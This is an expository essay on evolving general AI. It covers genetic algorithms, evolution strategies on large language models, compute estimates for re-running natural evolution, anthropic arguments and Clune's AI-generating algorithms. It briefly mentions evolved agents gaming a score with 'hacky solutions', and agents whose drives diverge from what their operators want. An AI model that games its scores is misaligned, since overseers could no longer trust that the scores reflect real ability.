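# Evolving general AI: competition between agents, the cost of large brains, and what evolved agents would want

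## Evolution as a search method, and why it is proposed as a route to general AI

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Engineers have used such methods since the 1960s on problems such as the shape of an airfoil. Some researchers want to use them to build general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all kinds of mental work. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) note that evolution is the only known process to have produced general intelligence, and argue from this that human-like AI will be reached by imitating it.

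Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) traces evolutionary search to several computer scientists who worked independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg's "evolution strategies" began with a population of two, a parent and one mutated offspring. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, used larger populations whose members exchanged parts. He originally set out to study how adaptation happens in nature, and the engineering uses came out of that work.

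### One small population, followed for two rounds

Every evolutionary algorithm needs a genome, the inherited description from which it builds an agent. The genome might list the connections of a neural network or the lines of a program. A typical run goes like this:

1. Create a population of random genomes.
2. Build an agent from each genome and score it on the task. Programmers call this score the agent's fitness.
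3. Select parents, giving better scorers more chances to be one.
4. Produce offspring by crossover, which swaps sections between two parents' genomes, and by mutation, which changes a few places at random.
5. Replace the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2.

*Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a worked example from the computer scientist David Goldberg, traces a genetic algorithm with four agents. Each agent's genome is a string of five binary digits, and its score is the square of the number the string represents. For example, 01101 (13) scores 169. The best possible string, 11111 (31), scores 961.

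| | The four genomes, with scores | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01101 (169), 11000 (576), 01000 (64), 10011 (361) | 293 | 576 |
| After round 1 | 01100 (144), 11001 (625), 11011 (729), 10000 (256) | 439 | 729 |
| After round 2 | 11011 (729), 11001 (625), 10000 (256), 11011 (729) | 585 | 729 |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score. At the start, 11000 holds 49% of the wheel and 01000 holds about 5%. Four spins happen to give 11000 two copies, 01101 and 10011 one each, and 01000 none. Crossover then swaps digits between the selected strings. One copy of 11000 swaps its last digit with 01101, which yields 11001 and 01100. The other copy swaps its last three digits with 10011, and one of the results, 11011, scores higher than both of its parents.

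In the second round, crossover produces no new strings. The average rises from 439 to 585 only because 01100 leaves no copies and a second 11011 takes its place. With an 8% slice of the wheel, 01100 had about a seven in ten chance of disappearing. Although it scored poorly, it carried the population's only 1 in the third position. Without it, selection and crossover can't produce 11111, but a single mutation in the third digit of 11011 would. Selection reduces variety, so the search needs a continuing source of it, such as mutation.

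### The conditions for natural selection

The example does not rely on its resemblance to biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences in fitness are inherited. While these hold, a population will evolve. In biology, fitness means the number of offspring an individual tends to leave, rather than a score. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that fitness itself need not be inherited. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. The conditions are therefore variation in a trait, heredity of that trait, and differences in reproduction that correlate with it.

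That list includes neither genes nor organisms. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance, and described experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube. With an enzyme to copy them and a chemical that hindered the copying, the original molecules doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, so the mutant would take over. A computer file that a program copies with occasional errors can meet the same conditions.

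Competition is not on the list either. Two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than either can use are not competing for anything, but Lewontin pointed out that natural selection still takes place if one divides faster. In an example of Godfrey-Smith's, one type divides every day and the other every second day, so after ten days the first has multiplied 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold. Anyone who expects competition between agents to produce intelligence is therefore relying on something beyond natural selection.

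Most present AI does not meet the conditions for evolution. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), a recent proposal to copy nature's route to intelligence, argues that AI developers already practise forms of selection but that their systems lack heritable variation, because many are single, monolithic models. It suggests adding a population of models and a process of mutation.

A designer must also decide how agents are selected. The worked example uses a formula. Hahm (2022), in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species*, objects that there is no agreed formula for intelligence, and that a population bred for one number tends to evolve "hacky solutions" that raise the number and little else. Hahm would drop the formula and have agents gather material in a simulated world to build their own offspring, so that whatever manages to reproduce is fit by definition.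 This avoids having to measure intelligence, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulation will favour intelligence.

### How much each trial teaches

The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which calculates how each of the network's weights should change to reduce its error. For a network with *d* weights (billions, in a large language model), each calculation yields *d* numbers, while an evolutionary algorithm gets only one number, a score, from each test of an agent. According to *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023), working from scores alone is slower by a factor of *d* in the worst case.

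Gradient descent requires every step of the calculation from the weights to the error to be differentiable. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) explains that evolution strategies need only the score of each mutant, so they also work where the score jumps or has no derivative. One such score is whether an animal in a simulated world starves before it breeds.

The worst case is also not typical. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the difficulty depends on how many independent directions the problem has. For example, if an engineer feeds a simple model every input twice, the model has twice as many weights but the problem is exactly as hard.

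Recent results bear this out to a degree that few would have predicted. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, fine-tuned a language model with about 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on an arithmetic game. In each of 500 rounds they made 30 offspring by adding random noise to all the weights, scored every offspring on 800 problems, and then moved the parent by

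Δθ = (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where N is the number of offspring, εᵢ is the noise added to offspring i, Zᵢ is how far that offspring scored above or below the group's average (in standard deviations), and α sets the size of the step. The parent thus shifts towards the noise of the better offspring and away from that of the worse. It improved steadily, even though for most of the run every one of its 30 offspring performed worse than it did.

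Their explanation is that a random change of this size, spread over billions of weights, damages all the offspring by roughly the same amount, and the small differences that remain still indicate which directions are good. In the simplest version of their model, the parent moves α in the useful direction and about α√((d − 1)/N) in irrelevant ones. With 7 billion weights (d) and 30 offspring (N), the irrelevant movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement, compared with more than 80,000 times for a single offspring. Averaging across the offspring matters. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 each time, the model learned markedly less.

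So in the form of evolution that copes with very large networks, no offspring replaces its parent, which is quite different from survival of the fittest. It also started with a language model that gradient descent had already trained. The one network that Dailey and colleagues evolved from random weights had only 60,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. *A projection-based framework for gradient-free and parallel learning* (2025) warns that score-only methods can need a prohibitive number of evaluations, and that still seems right for training large networks from scratch.

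Evolutionary algorithms also waste information from within an agent's lifetime. An agent may take thousands of actions, some clever and some fatal, but the algorithm records only how the life turned out. Abrantes and colleagues consider this the main theoretical disadvantage of evolutionary algorithms compared with reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards as it goes. They gave agents a reward designed to track the survival and reproduction of their genes, and relied on learning alone to improve the agents' behaviour. In two simple simulated worlds, these agents survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm.

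### From "evolution did it" to "engineers can do it"

If evolution is so wasteful, its success should encourage engineers more, because they can presumably do better. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew this conclusion early, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He pointed out that large brains had evolved separately in vertebrates and in the octopus and its relatives. The last common ancestor of the two groups had little more than a primitive net of nerves. Octopuses can work out how to uncork a container to reach a lobster, and crows frequently outwit people. Moravec wrote that several independent successes under evolution's constraints "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same". Birds, bats and insects had similarly shown that flight was possible before people managed it. A companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised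 1978), stated the general rule that if something has evolved naturally, designing its equal is not impossibly difficult.

The examples are weaker evidence than the rule requires. They show that problem-solving has evolved several times, but general AI is a claim about human-level ability, and Moravec conceded that no other species had developed a culture comparable to the human one. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a set of notes from the same month in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disputes Moravec's view that the main thing missing was computing power. According to the notes, the ideas of the day might not suffice even with a billion times more of it, and "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". The second point is consistent with Moravec's rule, which infers what people can design from what has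 evolved, but it means that the brain evolution produced need not be the best pattern to copy.

The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument as premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity* (2010). The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do so, people can probably produce AI before long, which Chalmers took to mean within centuries. The conclusion is that they probably will, unless something stops them. The reasoning behind the second premise is that people should be much faster than evolution because they have some foresight and evolution has none. Chalmers granted that a critic could reject this premise by arguing that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to duplicate. He listed artificial evolution as one of several paths to AI, along with brain emulation, direct programming and machine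 learning, and all of them had proved surprisingly difficult.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments of this form in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Both assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. This is less certain than it looks, because any beings who ask how hard it was will find that evolution produced them, however rarely it produces intelligence.

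According to the "argument from problem difficulty", creating intelligence cannot be that hard if a blind process did it, so engineers will probably succeed by some method. The argument then depends on how good engineers are, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument. Since they wrote, machine learning by gradient descent has gone further than any other path on Chalmers's list. This fits this version of the argument well but gives no particular reason to use evolution.

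The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" holds that people could run evolution themselves, on computers fast enough to repeat the relevant part of it. This argument depends on how the search works and how much computation it needs. Shulman and Bostrom judged that amount of computation to be far out of reach unless engineers can make the search vastly more efficient than nature's. The proposals of Hahm and of Abrantes and colleagues belong to this line of thought, and so, in part, does the computer scientist Jeff Clune's plan for algorithms that generate general AI.

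Even with unlimited computing, evolving a general AI would depend on what selection rewards. One question is whether competition drives intelligence upward. Abrantes and colleagues expect it to, because an agent's task gets harder whenever its rivals learn something useful. But Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection acts on contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between parasites and immune systems.

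A better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature, and where these disadvantages outweigh the benefits, selection will favour the simpler animal. Larger simulated brains also have a drawback, because every extra neuron adds to the computation needed to test each agent.

The last question is what the winning agents would want. An agent that never tries to reproduce leaves no descendants, so Hahm's simulated animals need drives of some kind, such as a desire for sweetness when their energy runs low. An agent with that desire need not want offspring or want to be useful to the people running the simulation.

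## How much computing it would take to repeat natural evolution

Whether people could evolve general AI on a computer depends on how many operations the search needs. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. They give the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. An evolutionary algorithm has to let every agent live in order to score it, so its total is a product of four numbers:

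total FLOP = population × generations × steps per life × FLOP per step

Population times generations gives the number of lives, and steps times FLOP per step gives the cost of one life. In a simple neural network, each step takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A network with twice as many weights therefore costs twice as much to test, and a fixed budget pays for half as many lives. Suppose a team has 10²⁴ FLOP to spend, each life lasts a million steps and the population is 10,000:

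| Weights in the network | FLOP per life | Lives the budget pays for | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 500 million | 50,000 |
| 2 billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 250 million | 25,000 |
| 100 billion | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 million | 500 |

Simulating a life takes far more computing when the brain is the size of a mammal's. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* estimates 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP for a thousand generations of 10,000 individuals, and 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP for a million generations of a billion individuals, which it uses to represent the evolution of mammals. Both ranges imply 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP per life. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate, would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, Google used about two and a half times as much to train its 2022 language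 model PaLM. A developer who uses gradient descent needs that much computing once, but a developer who evolves networks of that size needs it for every agent.

### Every insect's neurons, for a billion years

Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons a simulation of evolution would have to run. This leaves out most organisms, since the world holds 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, which have no neurons, and only about 10¹⁹ insects. Engineers have electricity, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, and evolving that chemistry may have taken up a large part of all natural selection. If the important ideas for AI lie in nervous systems, less than a billion years of evolution are relevant. The computer scientist Eric Baum partly disagrees, arguing that the way genomes are organised, which is older, was also a valuable discovery.

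The estimate has four steps:

1. Credit each of the 10¹⁹ insects alive at one time with 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This makes 10²⁴ neurons, which is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand each.
2. Multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵.
3. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million. More detailed models cost up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that lump neurons together cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. The range is therefore about 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.
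4. Multiply by 10⁹, so that a billion years of evolution fit into one year of computing.

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Their inputs produce the top of that range (10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹) but not the bottom. With their lowest figure for computation per neuron, the product is 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹, or 10³⁴. To reach 10³¹, each neuron would have to need only one operation every thousand seconds.

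Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of progress in computing would not close the gap, and the slip makes this conclusion look weaker than it is. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would bring about fifteen tenfold increases, enough to reach 10³¹ FLOP/s. That makes their conclusion doubtful at their published low end, but reaching the corrected figure of 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

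### Cotra's nematodes and the largest training runs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a long draft report that forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computing this might take with six quantities drawn from biology, called "biological anchors". The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

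Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. About 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any moment. At 10⁴ FLOP/s each, they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s between them. The 7 billion people of recent times, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, come to slightly less, and for nearly all of evolution there were few people or none. Cotra therefore let the nematode stand for the average ancestor:

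10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give the speed of a machine that would finish in a year. Multiplying that speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives a comparable total. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of 2026 is for xAI's language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
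|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as corrected above | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Developers keep many of their figures secret, but even if one has done an undisclosed run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, Cotra's total would still be two trillion times larger than that run. The two lower figures are close partly by luck. If Shulman and Bostrom had used only the simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOP/s, their total would have been 3 × 10⁴⁴.

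Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about twenty years. Present hardware could not support a run that large. In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors and drew more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per processor, together they would need about 200 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. They would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 17,000 years.

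Cotra used this figure as a soft upper limit, reasoning that human designs should be at least about as efficient as natural selection, and gave it a weight of only 10% in the forecast. AI has also come a long way with a tiny fraction of that computing. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The nematodes in Cotra's estimate perform that many operations in two seconds, and as many as Grok 4's training took in less than a minute. Gradient descent evidently gets far more out of each operation than natural selection did, so the evolution anchor is a fair guide to how much computing a plain copy of evolution would take, but a poor one to when general AI will arrive by other means.

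### What a designer could leave out

A sensible engineer would not copy evolution exactly, because much of the process is wasteful. Besides contests with parasites, which have nothing to do with intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste. In a deadly environment, an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn, so a mutation that improves learning spreads slowly, and later improvements that depend on it are delayed. Populations also get stuck on designs that no small change improves. An engineer could notice this and widen the search, or give the agents a smoothly graded series of intelligence tests. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring, and natural selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

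Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding all this would save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they had no basis for saying whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. Starting from Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, a saving of 5 orders would leave two billion times the computing used to train Grok 4, and a saving of 10 would leave 20,000 times. A saving of 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 performs in about ten seconds. Dailey and colleagues used more than that to evolve a language model's skill at small Sudoku puzzles, so a saving that large is clearly not possible from a total as low as Cotra's. From the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, however, saving 25 orders would leave 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little less than Grok 4 took. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary route might need savings of as many as thirty orders of magnitude, and they doubted that it would achieve them.

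Cotra also allowed for better algorithms. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Meandering Moose, reports that Cotra thought they could reduce the evolution anchor to no less than 10³⁶ FLOP, or 0.001% of the 2020 requirement. Cotra's overall forecast went wrong mainly on algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that AI training became about three times more efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a yearly gain of about 30%. Those gains came from networks trained by gradient descent, though, and there is no particular reason to expect the same from evolutionary search.

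Reducing the computing needed may also be harder than the list of evolution's inefficiencies suggests. In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin pointed out that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the neural networks of 2020 offer. Brains have elaborate feedback connections, and their wiring changes over an animal's life. Nobody knows how to specify that larger space, and searching a smaller one might take less computing but leave out the right design.

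### The cost of the world around the brains

The totals so far cover only brains. The computer must also simulate the animals' surroundings, because a simulated worm's neurons respond to what is around the worm. Sempere compares this with a program that plays Go, which must keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

Sempere did not estimate the computing required but offered two reference points. Minecraft, a video game set in a world of simple blocks, needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for predicting the weather delivers 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, without simulating anything below the atmosphere. Both figures are far smaller than the 10²⁵ FLOP/s that Cotra allows for brains. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that, over the whole of evolution, the hardware for one game of Minecraft would perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the hardware for an older atmospheric simulation would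 perform 4 × 10²⁹. Neither would noticeably change a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The simulated world could be much richer than that. Giving the environment as much computing as the brains would only double Cotra's total, and would be enough to run four copies of Minecraft for every 10-by-10-metre plot of the Earth's surface. Cotra had thought agents would probably need more computing than their surroundings, since game-playing programs use roughly as much computing as the games they play.

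The estimate changes if the computing needed grows with the number of animals rather than the size of the world. If each of the 10²¹ nematodes needed surroundings as detailed as Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The answer therefore depends on how coarse a world can be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on that question and made little progress. A smaller planet has fewer habitats, fewer animals and so fewer mutations. The sharpness of human senses might set the level of detail, although that ignores microbes and other creatures that shaped human evolution but cannot see.

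*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection to its limit. Evolution changes DNA, and what happens in an animal's brain matters to evolution only through its effect on survival and reproduction. The same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather. The post sees no reason to count neurons and ignore the rest, and proposes to simulate everything at the level of molecules, at one FLOP/s per atom:

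10²⁸ atoms per person × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁶ for other life and the environment × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

The post gives the answer as 10⁷⁰ and calls it about 10³⁰ times Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt treat this as a typing error and use 10⁶⁰, which is 10¹⁹ times Cotra's figure. They also doubt the inputs. Atoms affect one another, so one operation per atom per second is far too low an estimate. On the other hand, the factor of a million has no derivation, and many of those atoms had no bearing on intelligence.

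Shulman and Bostrom had already answered the demand for realism. They accepted that perfect physical accuracy would take far too much computing, but thought the environment most like nature was unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. A designed world could reward abstract reasoning over quick reflexes or keen eyesight, and programs already develop in environments as simple as a theorem prover. Testing an agent well might also take far fewer operations than a lifetime of its thinking. Giving the agents robot bodies in the real world would not help much, because robots move in real time and repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

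This reply is persuasive against the molecular estimate, which counts the computing needed to simulate a replica of the Earth that no engineer would need. It is less persuasive against Sempere's objection, because nobody has yet shown that general intelligence can evolve in a simulated world that takes little computing to run.

### A limit from energy

Ege Erdil, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt describe, counted neither neurons nor atoms and started from the energy that reaches the Earth. Computation uses energy for a basic physical reason. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states, 0 and 1, become one. The memory is now more orderly, and by the second law of thermodynamics the disorder has to go somewhere else, as heat. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that this takes:

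E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. The minimum is the same for a chip, a brain or a cell, so a planet's energy supply limits how many bits anything on it can have erased. We can calculate this limit without knowing which organisms did the computing, or how. It applies to all computing except reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

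The Earth receives and gives off about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the supply would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive (2 orders of magnitude).
- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 orders).
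- Real systems use far more energy than the minimum (4 to 5 orders).
- Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution (2 to 3 orders).

Together these come to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

Only the correction for temperature is simple physics, so 10⁴⁵ is a cautious guess rather than a strict limit. Without the last two reductions, the limit over a billion years would be about 10⁵¹ to 10⁵² FLOP. The molecular estimate of 10⁶⁰ is far above even that, but the two figures do not conflict. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A stone, for example, falls without anyone having to calculate its path. The energy limit therefore applies only to what living things computed, not to the simulation of their surroundings.

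Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower Erdil's figure. They assumed that the Earth's energy produced no more computation per joule than a human brain or a whole human body does, and they report upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The method as they describe it gives much larger numbers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Even at 10¹² FLOP/s, the lowest estimate they cite for the brain's speed, a billion years of the Earth's energy would power 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. At the more usual 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would power 2 × 10⁴⁷. If, as Erdil assumed, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy went into evolution, this second total falls to between 2 × 10⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁴⁵. The brain's efficiency therefore supports Erdil's estimate, which is 10,000 times Cotra's.

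### The chance that the Earth was lucky

These estimates are all based on one planet, where evolution did produce human-level intelligence. If it does so on only one planet in a million, anyone who repeated it with the same amount of computing would almost certainly fail. People could not discover this from their own history. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, and another in which one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Intelligent inhabitants of either universe would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, because they would not exist if it had failed.

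Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In an example that Shulman and Bostrom use, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people finds that their room is among the first ten, and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Someone who finds they are in one of those rooms should therefore give heads a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for worlds with many observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before the person looks at the room number. Seeing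 that the room is one of the first ten then shifts the odds back towards heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

The self-indication assumption nearly eliminates the problem when applied to evolution. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily has far more observers, so the assumption favours that kind of universe strongly enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to learning so much about biology from so little observation. Under the assumption, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must also become certain that there are.

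Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how easy or hard it was. The evidence has to come from facts that observers were not bound to find, such as intelligence outside the human line. The octopuses and crows that impressed Moravec come from lines that split from the human line at least 560 million and about 300 million years ago, respectively, and the elephant line split off about 100 million years ago. Complex learning and tool use appeared in all three, so evolving them from a simple nervous system can't have taken extraordinary luck.

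Evolution could still have needed luck in the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence. The last common ancestor of all these animals already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. No other living animal has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented it by occupying the niche first. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought.

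The timing of evolution provides further evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, each hard lock takes about the same fraction of an hour, even one that would take a million years on average, and about as much time is left over at the end.

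If evolution completed n hard steps within the Earth's habitable period, the chance that it completed them all in the first fraction f of that period is fⁿ. Humans appeared with perhaps 1.1 billion of the Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remaining, so f is 0.8. For seven steps, the chance of being this early is 21%. For twenty it is about 1%, and for a hundred it is 2 in 10 billion. The human line therefore can't have depended on a long series of improbable steps. The 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated probably contain one hard step at most.

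We can't tell from the number of steps how improbable each one was, and the model leaves out one kind of bad luck. Nervous systems might appear quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that never leads to intelligence and keeps better forms from getting started. Intelligence would then fail to evolve on most planets, but the history of a planet where it did evolve would look normal.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection is fully answered under the self-indication assumption and moderately weakened under the self-sampling assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but many of the specific ways it might be hard are ruled out, especially those in which the difficulty comes after the first nervous systems.

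An online discussion, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, translates this into computing. With n hard steps, the chance of success grows as the nth power of the time available, so one long run is much more useful than many short ones. Suppose one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds, a figure one participant derives from Hanson's later work on the distance between alien civilisations. With ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long has roughly even odds, because 100¹⁰ is 10²⁰. With three steps, it has to be about 5 million times as long, and with one step, 10²⁰ times. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil put the likely correction at no more than 6 orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Erdil also argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general AI all arose in the last 10 million years, too short a time for a hard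 step. Engineers who start with a working neural network can skip the origin of the neuron, unless the luck lay in some property of real neurons that the simplified versions lack.

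## Clune's proposal for algorithms that generate general AI, and what came of it

By the estimates above, a plain copy of natural evolution would take hundreds of trillions of times as much computing as the largest known training run, so anyone who wants to evolve general AI needs a version of evolution that takes far less. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, set out a plan for one. Researchers would design an "AI-generating algorithm" rather than an intelligent machine. The algorithm would be a simple process that starts with unintelligent agents and ends with general AI.

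### Two paths to general AI

Clune contrasted this plan with the "manual path" that most of the field was following. Researchers on that path discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as forms of memory, ways of exploring and methods of planning, and somebody then has to combine them. Clune listed more than fifty candidate blocks and suspected that others were missing, while the most ambitious machines of the time combined about six to thirteen. A block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, so finding the right combination might take a project like the Apollo programme.

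An AI-generating algorithm would learn the blocks for itself. Clune divided the work into three "pillars": learned architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments.

An architecture is the way a network's parts connect. People designed most architectures by hand, but an algorithm can search for them by training networks with many different designs and keeping the best. By 2019, networks found this way had beaten the hand-designed ones on two standard tests of image recognition.

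A similar outer search can find better ways of learning. It trains a network on many different tasks and rewards it for how quickly it learns each new one, much as evolution produced brains that learn fast. Ordinary networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones. Clune and colleagues trained a network in which some neurons control how much the others learn, and it coped with 600 tasks in a row.

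Clune considered generating environments the hardest pillar, and hardly anyone had worked on it. An agent needs the right training tasks in the right order, and nobody knows what those are for general AI. Self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, solves only part of the problem. A Go program that plays itself meets better and better opponents, but it only plays Go, so it will never learn to drive or write poetry. The algorithm has to generate new environments as well as new opponents.

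The algorithm can't simply favour environments that raise intelligence, because early agents have too little of it to measure. Clune gives the example of breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. A score can also lead the search the wrong way. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and a sponsor who paid engineers to heat food a little faster each year would probably not have got one. Clune therefore preferred an "open-ended" search, which keeps producing new environments along with agents that can handle them. General AI should eventually appear as the solution to one of these environments. Life on Earth developed this way. Gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them.

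### Why this path might be faster, and what might go wrong

Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but was very unsure. His main evidence was the history of machine learning. In computer vision, programmers first wrote the rules for recognising objects. Later they designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the whole task and did better. Clune expected the same to happen to the design of AI itself. An algorithm that learns everything can also easily use extra computing power as it becomes available, and a small team can start on one without waiting for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

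The need for computing is also the plan's main weakness. Clune granted that the manual path uses computing more efficiently and might succeed before AI-generating algorithms had enough of it. Clune hoped to find the few features that made evolution work and copy them without "a planet-sized computer". Clune objected to calling the plan evolutionary, partly because gradient descent could also run the outer search, and partly because many researchers had dismissed evolutionary methods and might not consider the idea fairly.

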